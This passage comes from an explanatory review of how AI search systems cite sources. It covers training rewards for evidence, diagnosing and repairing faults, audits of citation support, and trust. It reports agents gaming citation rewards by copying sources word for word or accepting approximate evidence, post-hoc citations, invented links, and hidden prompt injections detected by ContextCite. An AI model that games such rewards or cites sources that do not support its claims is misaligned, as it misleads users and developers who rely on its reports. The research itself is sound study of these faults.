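| Reward for right answers | 18.9% | 26.1% | 52.0% | 51.1% |
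| Reward for right answers and evidence | 24.8% | 33.3% | 57.7% | 56.3% |

Rewarding evidence improved accuracy on all four sets, by an average of six percentage points over rewarding right answers alone. In these tests the agents could work with twice as much text as in training. When they were limited to the training amount, rewarding right answers alone also helped on every set. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts the agents learned from that reward, which save space but fail on questions that need more careful checking.

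The evidence also improved. On a set of BrowseComp questions that all three versions solved, the version trained with the evidence reward supported and connected an average of 5.2 of the roughly ten statements in each question, or about half. The average was 4.0 for the version trained on right answers alone and 4.5 before reinforcement learning.

This method needs questions with a single known answer. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to write long, cited reports on open-ended questions. A language model scored each report against criteria written for that question, and the agent earned an extra reward for citations that supported its claims. This reinforcement learning raised the agent's score from 72.3 to 88.3 on a test of questions about scientific literature that includes citation quality. OpenAI's Deep Research, which is much more expensive, scored 79.6.

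Developers can also train a model without asking a judge whether a source supports a passage. *ATTRICITE* (2026) describes training a small model to find the source for a passage in a scientific paper, with a reward that depends only on whether its final choice is correct. The search results exclude the paper containing the passage, because its bibliography would reveal the answer. The reward is simple to calculate, but it has the same problem as lists of correct answers, since another source might support the passage just as well.

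### When a reward favours the appearance of evidence

A model trained to please a judge may learn to produce answers that only look well supported. Developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and these choices do not always distinguish good citations from bad ones.

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 such choices on a public website between March and May 2025. Users asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search, and could vote for the one they preferred. The researchers then estimated how an answer's features related to its chance of winning, using the same kind of formula as WebGPT's reward model.

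Users tended to prefer answers with more citations (coefficient 0.209). An answer with a one-unit advantage in citations, on the researchers' normalised scale, would beat an otherwise equally matched answer about 55% of the time. Longer answers also did better (coefficient 0.334).

Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Users favoured supporting and irrelevant citations about equally, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant relationship with users' votes, perhaps only because they were too rare to measure.

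These correlations do not prove that adding irrelevant citations wins votes. Answers with many citations may be better in other ways. Some of the "irrelevant" citations were near misses, where the page was on a related subject or the claim went slightly beyond what the page supported, and users may have liked those answers because they were useful. But training a model on these votes alone would do little to make it produce supporting citations rather than irrelevant ones.

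Asking raters directly about support reduces this problem, but the reward can still favour one quality at the expense of another. When Menick and colleagues used the reward model to select from more candidate answers, the version of GopherCite trained with reinforcement learning gave a smaller share of plausible answers to ELI5 questions. Some raters' preferences also depended more on an answer's structure than on its content.

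Automatic judges can apply loose standards. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the instructions for a judge used to train research agents define a statement as fully supported if "most" of its information comes from the source and the two texts are almost identical. A statement can count as partly supported even if a small part of it contradicts the source. Under the attribution standard, either kind of statement could fail because of one wrong detail. The instructions may also reward copying more than fair paraphrase. In addition, 40% of the citation reward is for structure, so a well-formatted citation can receive some reward even if it doesn't support the statement.

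Shao and colleagues describe agents copying text word for word from their sources to raise citation precision. The sources easily support the copied sentences, but the resulting report may not answer the question. To address this, the researchers keep changing the criteria during training. At each step, a language model compares several of the agent's reports and writes new criteria, including penalties for tricks such as copying. Software then keeps the criteria on which the reports' scores differ most. The agent's overall gains come from the whole training method, so they do not show how much the penalties contributed.

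Zhang and colleagues tested some of their safeguards separately on the smaller model. When they stopped requiring evidence to connect to the final answer, the agent learned to find names that fitted individual clues but had nothing to do with the answer. Its accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. When they also rewarded evidence for wrong answers, accuracy fell to 13.3%, slightly below the 14.1% it had before reinforcement learning. Raising the weight of evidence in the reward from 30% to 50% lowered accuracy on all four sets of questions. They did not separately test another safeguard, a limit of 20 cited pages per answer, which stops agents from getting a higher reward by citing everything they find.

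They also checked their judge against people, who agreed with it on 95.1% of 164 decisions about support. But all of these decisions came from ten attempts by an agent that had not yet had reinforcement learning, and that training could teach the agent to produce the kinds of evidence that the judge gets wrong.

One of their successful examples suggests that agents can still learn to settle for approximate evidence. The question described a spy who revealed his identity "to a group of foreign officers" in Asia. The agent found an article in which an old acquaintance recognised him in Shanghai. It noted the difference in its reasoning, added "but we can cite that", and treated the clue as confirmed. The final answer was right and the article supported what the agent wrote about it, but the article did not show that the spy had revealed his identity to a group of foreign officers.

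### From paid raters to ordinary users

In development experiments, raters examine the evidence to judge how well it supports a model's answers, but these raters are unlike most users. *WebGPT* reports that its raters usually had a university degree and passed a paid trial, and that they took about ten minutes over each comparison. Five of them provided about half the data. Menick and colleagues trained only on data from raters who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of a set of test comparisons.

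WebGPT's raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. OpenAI plausibly argues that references make judgements more accurate and consistent, but these raters all had references, so their rate of agreement does not show how much the references helped. Someone who reads an answer quickly, with no instructions to examine its claims, may benefit much less from them.

The voters in *Search Arena* are closer to ordinary users because they asked their own questions and decided what to look at. However, they chose to visit a website for comparing AI systems, and their votes record only which answer they liked. Someone who voted for an answer with irrelevant citations might never have opened them, or might have opened them and valued the answer for another reason. To find out whether sources help people catch mistakes, researchers need to show the same wrong answers to some people with sources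 and to others without.

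## How developers use cited evidence to find and repair faults

When a rater or user reports a wrong answer, the developer has to work out which part of the system caused it. This is hard to tell from the answer alone. Cited passages, together with a record of what the system searched for and found, let the developer rule out some causes quickly.

### Four faults behind one wrong answer

Suppose a town's website has an assistant that answers questions using the town's pages. Someone asks when the library closes on Saturdays, and the assistant replies "5 pm", but the library has closed at 2 pm since September. Any of four faults could produce this reply.

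| Fault | What the developer finds | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| The system never found the current page | The search results cover only other libraries | Correct the search query if it was too vague; otherwise improve the search component |
| The model misread the page | The cited page gives 2 pm for Saturday and 5 pm for Friday | Have the model answer again from the same page, or lay out the timetable more clearly |
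| The source is out of date | The cited page gives 5 pm and dates from last year | Update or remove the page, or make the search favour newer ones |
| The model ignored its sources | The search results give 2 pm, and none of them mentions 5 pm | Instruct or train the model to rely on the documents |

A language model might say a library closes at 5 pm because it relied on an outdated web page. A developer who saw the answer without its source might retrain the model, when the real problem was the page. Checking whether the page supports the answer wouldn't reveal that the page is outdated, so somebody also has to know when the library really closes.

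*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar way of matching fixes to faults. A small model reads the record of a failed attempt and finds the earliest faulty step. If the retrieved documents already contained the answer, the system reasons from them again. If a sensible query found nothing useful, the system rewords it and fetches more documents. If the query was misguided, for example because it contained the wrong name, the system makes a new plan. In each case it keeps the work done before the fault.

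Jiao and colleagues tested this method with three search agents, each running on two open models of about 8 billion parameters. It repaired 12% to 23% of failed answers, while starting again repaired 7% to 17%. The method did better in all six combinations of agent and model. However, an answer counted as failed if its wording did not exactly match the reference answer, so some repairs only reworded answers that were already right. In everyday use there is no reference answer, so the developer first needs another way to learn that an answer is wrong.

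### Where search-augmented models go wrong

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) diagnosed the errors of stronger models. They gathered 144 questions about facts that typically change over days or weeks, such as sports records. With web search, GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.6%, the two best results among the models tested.

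The researchers first checked the reference answers by hand. In 76% of the annotation errors they found, the true answer had changed since someone wrote the reference. They then used software called TREKTRACE to diagnose the genuine failures:

1. TREKTRACE checks whether the search results included the pages known to contain the answer, or other pages with the same information.
2. If they did not, a language model judges the search queries. Reasonable queries point to a fault in the search tool, and poor ones to a fault in how the model searched.
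3. The tested model answers again from the correct pages alone. If it is still wrong, it cannot interpret them properly.
4. If it is now right, it answers once more from the correct pages mixed with everything else the search returned. If it goes wrong again, the other pages distracted it.

TREKTRACE runs the last two tests even when the search missed the correct pages, so one failure can have two causes. The shares below therefore add up to more than 100%.

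| Model | Failures with a fault in searching | Failures with a fault in using the pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.1% | 100% |

Distraction was the main problem in using the pages, although misinterpretation became more common on harder questions. The percentages and significance tests are based on only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference between the two columns is statistically significant for both models.

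Two PhD students reviewed TREKTRACE's diagnoses of 94 failures. Their agreement with TREKTRACE, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The students could already see the diagnoses they were checking, which probably raised the figure. The few disagreements arose when TREKTRACE reported a search fault even though another page in the results contained the answer.

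Hu and colleagues contrast their result with that of Jiao and colleagues, who identified retrieval as the main bottleneck. Both could be right, since Jiao and colleagues used much smaller models and different questions. Their method also records only the earliest fault, so when a search misses a page, it doesn't show whether the model would have misread that page anyway.

To study distraction, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini fixed sets of documents. The model answered 70.8% of questions correctly when it had only the right pages, and 64.6% when the set also included outdated pages. Accuracy fell to 55.6% when some of the added pages answered a slightly different question, such as which *artist* has won the most Album of the Year awards. It was 43.1% when the added pages also included false and misleadingly redated ones, and 34.0% when the researchers hid the web addresses as well.

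Having a model judge each page before answering raised accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%, but slightly lowered it, from 64.6% to 62.5%, when the only distractors were outdated pages. A developer therefore needs to know what kind of page misled the model before choosing a fix.

### What developers can see

These diagnoses depend on what a provider's interface returns with an answer. Citations alone cannot show whether the assistant found the library's current page, because it may have found that page and cited another. TREKTRACE therefore uses the search queries and every address in the results.

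Interfaces differ in how much they reveal. Wallat and colleagues used Cohere's template for its Command R+ model. Under this template, the model first lists the documents it predicts are relevant and those it should cite. It then writes the answer twice, once without citations and once with citations attached to particular words.

Gemini's built-in search tool did not expose its results, so Hu and colleagues connected the model to OpenAI's search instead. Their diagnosis therefore describes Gemini working with OpenAI's search. A developer who uses the built-in tool could not run the same test on it.

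Citations attached to a few words make a particular claim easier to trace, but only if they are on the right words. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer has five citations on the words "novel" and "the choice", and none on "three months".

### Repairing answers automatically

If software can find evidence that contradicts a sentence, it can also try to correct the sentence. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) is an early system that does this for text from any language model. It writes questions about each claim in an answer, searches the web for each question and keeps the most relevant passage. A language model then compares the passage with the answer and, if the passage contradicts the answer, edits the answer as little as possible.

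For example, one answer gave 2016 as the year an Indian pay commission submitted its report. RARR found a passage with the date 19 November 2015 and changed only the year in the answer.

Gao and colleagues measured how much of the edited text was supported by its evidence and how much of the original was kept. An editor that replaces the answer with copied text scores poorly on the second measure. On answers to Natural Questions, their editor, RARR, raised the share of fully supported sentences from 35.4% to 43.4%, and 90% of its revisions completely preserved the original intent. An earlier editor, EFEC, reached 48.3% but preserved the intent only 16% of the time. It often lost the intent by dropping sentences or condensing the whole answer into one.

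More than half the sentences still lacked full support after RARR's edits, partly because RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model with access to tools. The model corrected all 33 of its unsupported claims when it received evidence that ruled them out, but changed none of them after a response that contained no information.

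RARR could also make a correct answer wrong. One answer correctly gave NBC as the network that aired the series *In the Heat of the Night*. RARR found a page inviting people to watch the series on MeTV, which shows repeats, and replaced NBC with MeTV. In another case, it corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four per hand, but left in place the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five.

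The wording of a search can determine whether the system finds an error. When Gao and colleagues searched with the sentence "California actually produces the most peaches", they found an article that supported it. RARR's own question, "Which state produces the most peaches?", returned a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares three ways of handling unsupported claims: deleting them, replacing them with text from the source, and rewriting them. The researchers took 916 answers that a detector had flagged and split them into separate claims. A language model then checked each claim against the source to find the unsupported ones.

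One claim was that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the prison term but not the arrest date. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

Deletion kept 64.3% of the text on average, and rewriting kept 80.1%. According to one automatic judge, the share of answers with unsupported content fell from 91.4% to 65.3% after deletion and to 70.5% after rewriting. A stricter judge still flagged unsupported content in about 95% of answers after deletion. All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than any one judge's percentages.

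The repairs also damaged good answers. The system edited 83.5% of the answers that human annotators considered free of unsupported content, and only 40% of the claims that the checker flagged overlapped with text the annotators had marked as unsupported. A developer who uses such a tool could remove many true, well-supported statements along with the false ones.

Selecting the evidence before writing makes some of these repairs unnecessary, but it can lose content. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the selected passage may leave out a qualifier.

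Other tools repair the citations. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system for writing fact-checking articles. The system looks for factual sentences without a citation and, if it finds a passage that supports one, cites that passage. A citation added afterwards helps readers check the sentence but does not show where the sentence came from.

### When a citation points to the wrong fault

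Suppose the library assistant learned "5 pm" in training and cited last year's page because it contained the same time. The citation supports the answer, so the developer concludes that the old page caused the error and deletes the page. The assistant still answers "5 pm" because it learned that time in training.

Wallat and colleagues tested how easily a model cites documents it did not need. They gave Command R+ questions from Natural Questions, each with five retrieved documents, and recorded its cited answers. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor Penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. The phrase supports nothing without context, so adding it should not lead the model to cite that document.

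When the model repeated the phrase in its new answer, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was a random one, 57% if the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. This suggests that the model often chose citations by matching words.

Wallat and colleagues say that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized, but their test does not fully support that claim. The 57% is how often the model cited a relevant document after the researchers planted a phrase in it, and ordinary documents contain no planted phrases. The model may also have used the original document and just added a second citation. The researchers acknowledge that they assume the added text does not change how the model reaches its answer.

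A more direct test is to remove a passage and see whether the model still gives the same answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed an efficient way of doing this:

1. Software splits the documents into sentences and removes a random selection of them.
2. It calculates how likely the model would be to give its original answer from the remaining text.
3. It repeats this with other random selections, often only 32 in total.
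4. It estimates how much each sentence contributed to the answer.

If *p* is the probability of the original answer, the last step fits the formula

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

Here *v*₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if it is missing, and *w*₁ is that sentence's score. The constant *b* reflects how likely the answer is with no documents. The fitting method pushes most scores to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

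In the library example, suppose the probability of "5 pm" is 90% with the old page and 10% without it. The left side of the formula falls from 2.2 to −2.2, so the page gets a high score of 4.4 and the developer should fix the page. If the probability falls only to 88% without the page, the score is about 0.2, and deleting the page will not help.

This method also helps when the model has misread a page. A search for supporting evidence might find nothing, because no page gives 5 pm for Saturday. But ContextCite would point to the line with Friday's hours if that line led the model to its answer. It can also find instructions that an attacker hid in a web page to control the model's answer. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, it ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

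The researchers also used this test to help a model check its own answers. They gave Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the sentences that had most influenced its answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones much better this way than when it reread all the documents.

A low score means that the model could have given the answer without the passage, since the same information may be in its training data or in another document. It does not show that the model ignored the passage. The method also requires the probability of the original answer, which a developer may be unable to get from a commercial model.

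Matching sentences by similarity is simpler but can hide invented content. In *Think Before You Attribute*, Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2025) built a system that links each sentence of an answer to the most similar passage in a document. They tried it on three chatbots' summaries of a scientific paper. ChatGPT's summary included invented statements, which the system linked to seemingly random passages.

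The system could not report that nothing in the paper matched. It used features such as a sentence's length and readability to predict whether the sentence needed a citation, but these features do not show whether the sentence is true.

If the fault lies in what the model learned, the developer has to look at the training data. *LLM ATTRIBUTOR* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that estimates which training examples made a particular phrase more likely. In its example, a fictional developer's model generates text blaming the 2023 Hawaii wildfires on "directed-energy weapons". The tool traces the phrase to a social media post that spread this conspiracy theory. The developer removes the post, adds reliable articles and retrains the model, which then gives dry and gusty weather as the cause. This scenario is not a controlled experiment, and the method only works for developers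 who have access to the training data.

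## Audits: how often citations support the answers they accompany

Checking a citation can expose an error only if the source is relevant to the answer. Since 2023, researchers and journalists have collected answers from released systems and compared them with the pages they cite. The share of statements without full support ranges from about one in nine to about half across these audits, and much of that range exists because the auditors counted different things.

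### AI search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues, who defined citation recall and precision, audited four AI search engines in February and March 2023. They gave each 1,450 questions, including real Google searches, questions from Reddit and essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. They left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which did not yet cite sources within their answers.

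Paid raters who had passed a qualification test checked each sentence against the pages it cited. They also scored how helpful and informative each answer seemed.

| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

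Average recall was 51.5% and average precision 74.5%. YouChat accounts for much of the low recall, while the other three engines averaged 65%. Recall also depended on the question. It was 63.4% for Google searches with a short answer on Wikipedia, but 44.3% for the All Souls essay questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that when a search finds no page that directly answers the question, the engine writes sentences that no page supports.

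Some of the errors would be hard to spot for someone new to the subject. One answer credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system, and cited NASA. But the NASA page reports the first time researchers used the telescope to confirm that such a planet exists.

Across the four engines, citation precision and usefulness scores had a correlation of −0.96. Bing Chat had the highest precision and the lowest usefulness score, and YouChat had the reverse. Liu and colleagues think copying explains this, because copied text nearly always matches its source but may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Its citations supported those statements, but the statements were irrelevant to the question.

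Four engines are too few to establish a general rule, and their usefulness scores were close. Still, the raters did not find YouChat's answers less useful, even though its citations were the worst.

### Medical answers

SourceCheckup, a 2025 evaluation by Wu and colleagues, tested whether the sources that language models cited supported the models' medical statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, working links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even from models that retrieved documents.

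Later papers report SourceCheckup's figures differently. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) says 50% to 90% of citations did not give full support, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) gives the same range for statements. But *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) says 30% to 50% of statements may lack adequate support.

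The two ranges would be compatible if the higher one referred to whole answers, because one unsupported statement makes an answer fail. If each statement independently has a 30% chance of lacking support, about 76% of answers with four statements (1 − 0.7⁴) will contain at least one unsupported statement.

### News answers

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism published a test of eight AI search tools in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok-2, Grok-3 and Gemini. The testers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and chose an excerpt from each article for which a Google search returned the original among its first three results. They gave every excerpt to each tool, for a total of 1,600 queries, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and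 web address.

The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining to answer. They invented some links and cited copied or syndicated versions of some articles. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones, and a publisher's licensing deal with an AI company did not guarantee accurate citations.

A reader who follows an invented link finds nothing to check, while a copied article may contain the right text but hide who published it. People rarely paste in an excerpt to find out where it came from, so the test differs from ordinary use. It measures whether a tool can identify a source, not whether its usual citations support its answers.

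The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC studied AI assistants' answers to questions about current affairs. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from those broadcasters judged 2,709 answers, and the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the results.

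Significant sourcing problems appeared in 31% of the answers. A sourcing problem could be a claim that the cited source did not support, a false or uncheckable attribution, or no sources at all. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would have been about 18%.

One answer had several of these problems. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and Gemini attributed part of its answer to a Radio France programme. The link led instead to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information in the answer. The Radio France programme was also satirical, so it would have been an unsuitable source even if the link had been correct.

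The journalists knew the subjects well, but they worked for organisations with an interest in how AI companies use their reporting. Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which may have encouraged false attributions. The results suggest some progress. In the BBC's part of the study, 37% of answers had a significant problem of any kind, compared with 51% in its previous study, published in February 2025.

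### Citing sources and answering correctly

Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots with web search from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day they used a language model to write multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC articles in six languages, 2,100 in all. Software scored the answers and counted how many included at least one link.

| Chatbot | Answers with a citation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
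| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 85.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 93.7% |

GPT-5 cited sources more often than Gemini 3 Pro but was wrong more than twice as often. Across all six chatbots, the rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31, which is not statistically significant, though a test with so few chatbots could easily miss a real relationship. The correlation also compares chatbots with one another, so it does not show whether a given chatbot is more accurate when it cites something.

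Suzgun and colleagues did not check whether the cited pages supported the answers, but their error analysis suggests that some probably did. In about a third of the errors, the chatbot had found a relevant source whose details differed from those in the BBC article. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language maritime sources put them at 10% to 12%. A chatbot that answered from the English sources got the question wrong, even though those sources supported its answer.

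### Three audits of Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above its ordinary search results. Three audits in 2026 measured how well the citations support the summaries, and got very different results.

Xu and colleagues carried out the analysis behind the figure of one in nine that Petrova reported. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026 they entered 55,393 trending searches, of which 7,583 produced an overview. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 short claims and compared each one with the full text of the pages the overview cited. It found that 11.0% lacked support:

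- For 7.0% of claims, none of the pages addressed the claim.
- For 2.7%, a page contradicted the claim.
- For 1.4%, the pages disagreed with one another.

One overview contradicted its sources by describing Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon. According to the sources, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

The true rate could be lower. Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media and video sites, which the overviews often cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them, so correct forecasts counted as unsupported.

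Other choices raised the measured rate. A claim passed if any page cited anywhere in the overview supported it, even if the reader would have to open eight pages to find the right one. The researchers also accepted some loose inferences. One overview gave 10:30 p.m. as the expected end of the 2026 Oscars, and the claim passed even though the only source with that time was about the 2025 ceremony.

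*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports an audit of AI Overviews that Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, carried out for *The New York Times*. The audit used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. GPT-5 judged whether each overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own model judged whether the sources supported each claim.

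Of the 1,609 Google overviews from early 2026 that Oumi could assess, 91% gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported. Sources supported 67% of individual claims. This measure is strict because Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so a claim failed even if the evidence was in the next paragraph.

The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the *Times* article, describes an overview that gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened in May 1986. The overview cited a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog with an approximate date, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A reader who opened all three would have reason to doubt the answer but would need another source to confirm the correct date.

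Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Errors in its reference answers could affect the 91% but not the 67%, which does not depend on them. Google's other objection applies to both figures.

Oumi also compared overviews from before and after Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. On 158 questions it could assess both times, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%. But the share of overviews that gave the right answer and also contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The sample is small, but it suggests that answers can become harder to check even as they become more accurate.

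*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the three audits, covers health. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, the researchers entered 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations. An earlier public version of Oumi's model compared each cited statement with the pages cited for it and classified 47.1% of the statements as supported. On a sample of 100 statements, the model classified fewer as supported than people did, so the researchers estimated a corrected rate of 56.7%, with a margin of error of more than ten percentage points either way.

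In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that advice.

| Audit | Questions | Where the auditors looked for support | Claims or statements with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | All pages cited in the overview | 89% |
| Webb | Difficult factual questions | Only the passages that Google's links pointed to | 67% |
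| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | Pages cited for that statement | 47%, or 57% after correction |

The subject alone cannot explain the low figure for health. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, the highest rate among their 19 categories. But they had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches. The questions in Agnoli and colleagues' audit averaged 44 words and often described complicated situations.

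The health figure also leaves out factual statements without a citation, which made up another 20.8% of all statements. Liu and colleagues would have counted these as failures of recall. Including them would reduce the share of supported statements from 57% to about 40%, setting aside statements the researchers could not check because a page was unavailable. Overviews with no citations were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

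Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by doctors. Overviews with better-supported statements did not score higher for accuracy and completeness (correlation 0.01), and overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. One possible explanation is that the model mostly answered from its training and added sources afterwards. Another is that the overviews lost most of their points for omissions, which can't be found by checking whether sources support the statements an answer does make.

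### Links that lead nowhere

A citation can also fail because its web address does not work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links in answers that ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave to 100 research questions. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not work, depending on the system.

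The researchers looked up each address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, to separate invented addresses from pages that had disappeared. Between 3% and 13% of all the addresses did not work and had no archived copy, so they had probably never existed. Rao and colleagues call these figures conservative, but they acknowledge that the archive misses some real pages. A page that vanished before the archive saved it would count as invented, so the true share could be lower.

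Two of the systems were research agents. For OpenAI's agent, 10.1% of links did not work, but most of those had an archived copy. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, 18.5% did not work, and most of those had no archived copy. The Gemini agent gave an average of 113 links per question, so about 15 per question probably led to pages that had never existed.

Broken links are relatively easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool that tests links and looks for archived copies, and told them to correct their answers. The share of links confirmed as broken fell from between 5% and 16% to below 1%. A similar check could catch some of the invented references that have appeared in court filings and academic papers, but it cannot show whether a working page supports the answer.

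### Why the rates differ

Suppose a report has ten sentences, each with one link. Six links lead to articles that fully support their sentences, two lead to relevant articles that support only part of their sentences, one leads to an article about something else, and one is dead. Four auditors could each describe this report differently and all be correct.

| What the auditor counts | Failure rate |
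|---|---|
| Links that do not work | 10% |
| Links that do not lead to a relevant page | 20% |
| Sentences without full support | 40% |
| Reports with at least one fault | 100% |

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured the first three of these separately in *Cited but Not Verified*. They built their own research agent and ran it with 14 language models, so their results describe the models and not the companies' released research products. The table shows four of the models.

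| Model | Links that work | Relevant pages | Facts with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Checking only whether GPT-5.4's links worked would have found no faults, even though more than half of its citations would have failed a check for support. The most common faults were also the hardest to notice. Readers discover a dead link when they click it, and can often recognise an irrelevant page from its title, but they have to read a relevant article carefully to notice that it doesn't support a detail in the answer.

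The low support scores partly reflect the method. Onweller and colleagues treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it. Some of those sentences may have been marked unsupported because they were checked against a source that was never meant to support them.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on the agent's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% with GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% with Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suggest that the models mixed up facts when they had to combine more material. If so, a quick answer and a long report from the same model could have very different rates of support.

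### What audits leave out

Most audits of support do not assess whether the source is reliable. The *Times* article describes how Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post naming himself the winner of a made-up hot-dog-eating championship for technology journalists. A day later, Google named him the best hot-dog eater in the field and cited his victory. The post fully supported the answer, so the citation would have passed such an audit.

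An answer can be correct even when its citations don't support it. In Oumi's audit, more than half of the overviews gave the right answer but contained at least one unsupported claim. Oumi did not establish how many of those claims were false.

Auditors outside Google also usually cannot tell whether a citation is faithful. Webb points out that Google does not reveal what text its model receives. The model may use parts of a page that the link does not highlight, or sources that it does not cite.

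The biggest omission in these audits is what readers do with cited answers. Xu and colleagues state that they measured what overviews contain and cite, not what people do with them. Liu and colleagues' raters spent about four minutes on each answer with citations, but they had instructions to compare it with its sources. Software can compare thousands of claims with their sources.

An audit can therefore find that a source contradicts an answer without showing that anyone would notice. The page about Artemis II correctly described the mission's path, but a reader who stopped at the overview would not have seen that description.

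## Experiments on trust: what the presence of a citation does

Auditors compare answers with their sources, but many readers see only the answer and its links. Three experiments tested whether citations or source labels alone change how much people trust an answer.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

Ding and colleagues took their idea of trust from the philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). For Baier, trusting people means letting them take care of something that matters to you, with some freedom to decide how. For example, people trust a postman to deliver their letters without tampering with them. That trust makes people vulnerable, because the postman could abuse that freedom and hide the abuse.

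People can reduce the risk of trusting someone by monitoring them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* points out that the more closely people monitor someone, perhaps beyond some threshold, the less they trust that person. By the same reasoning, a user who trusts a chatbot accepts its answers without checking them.

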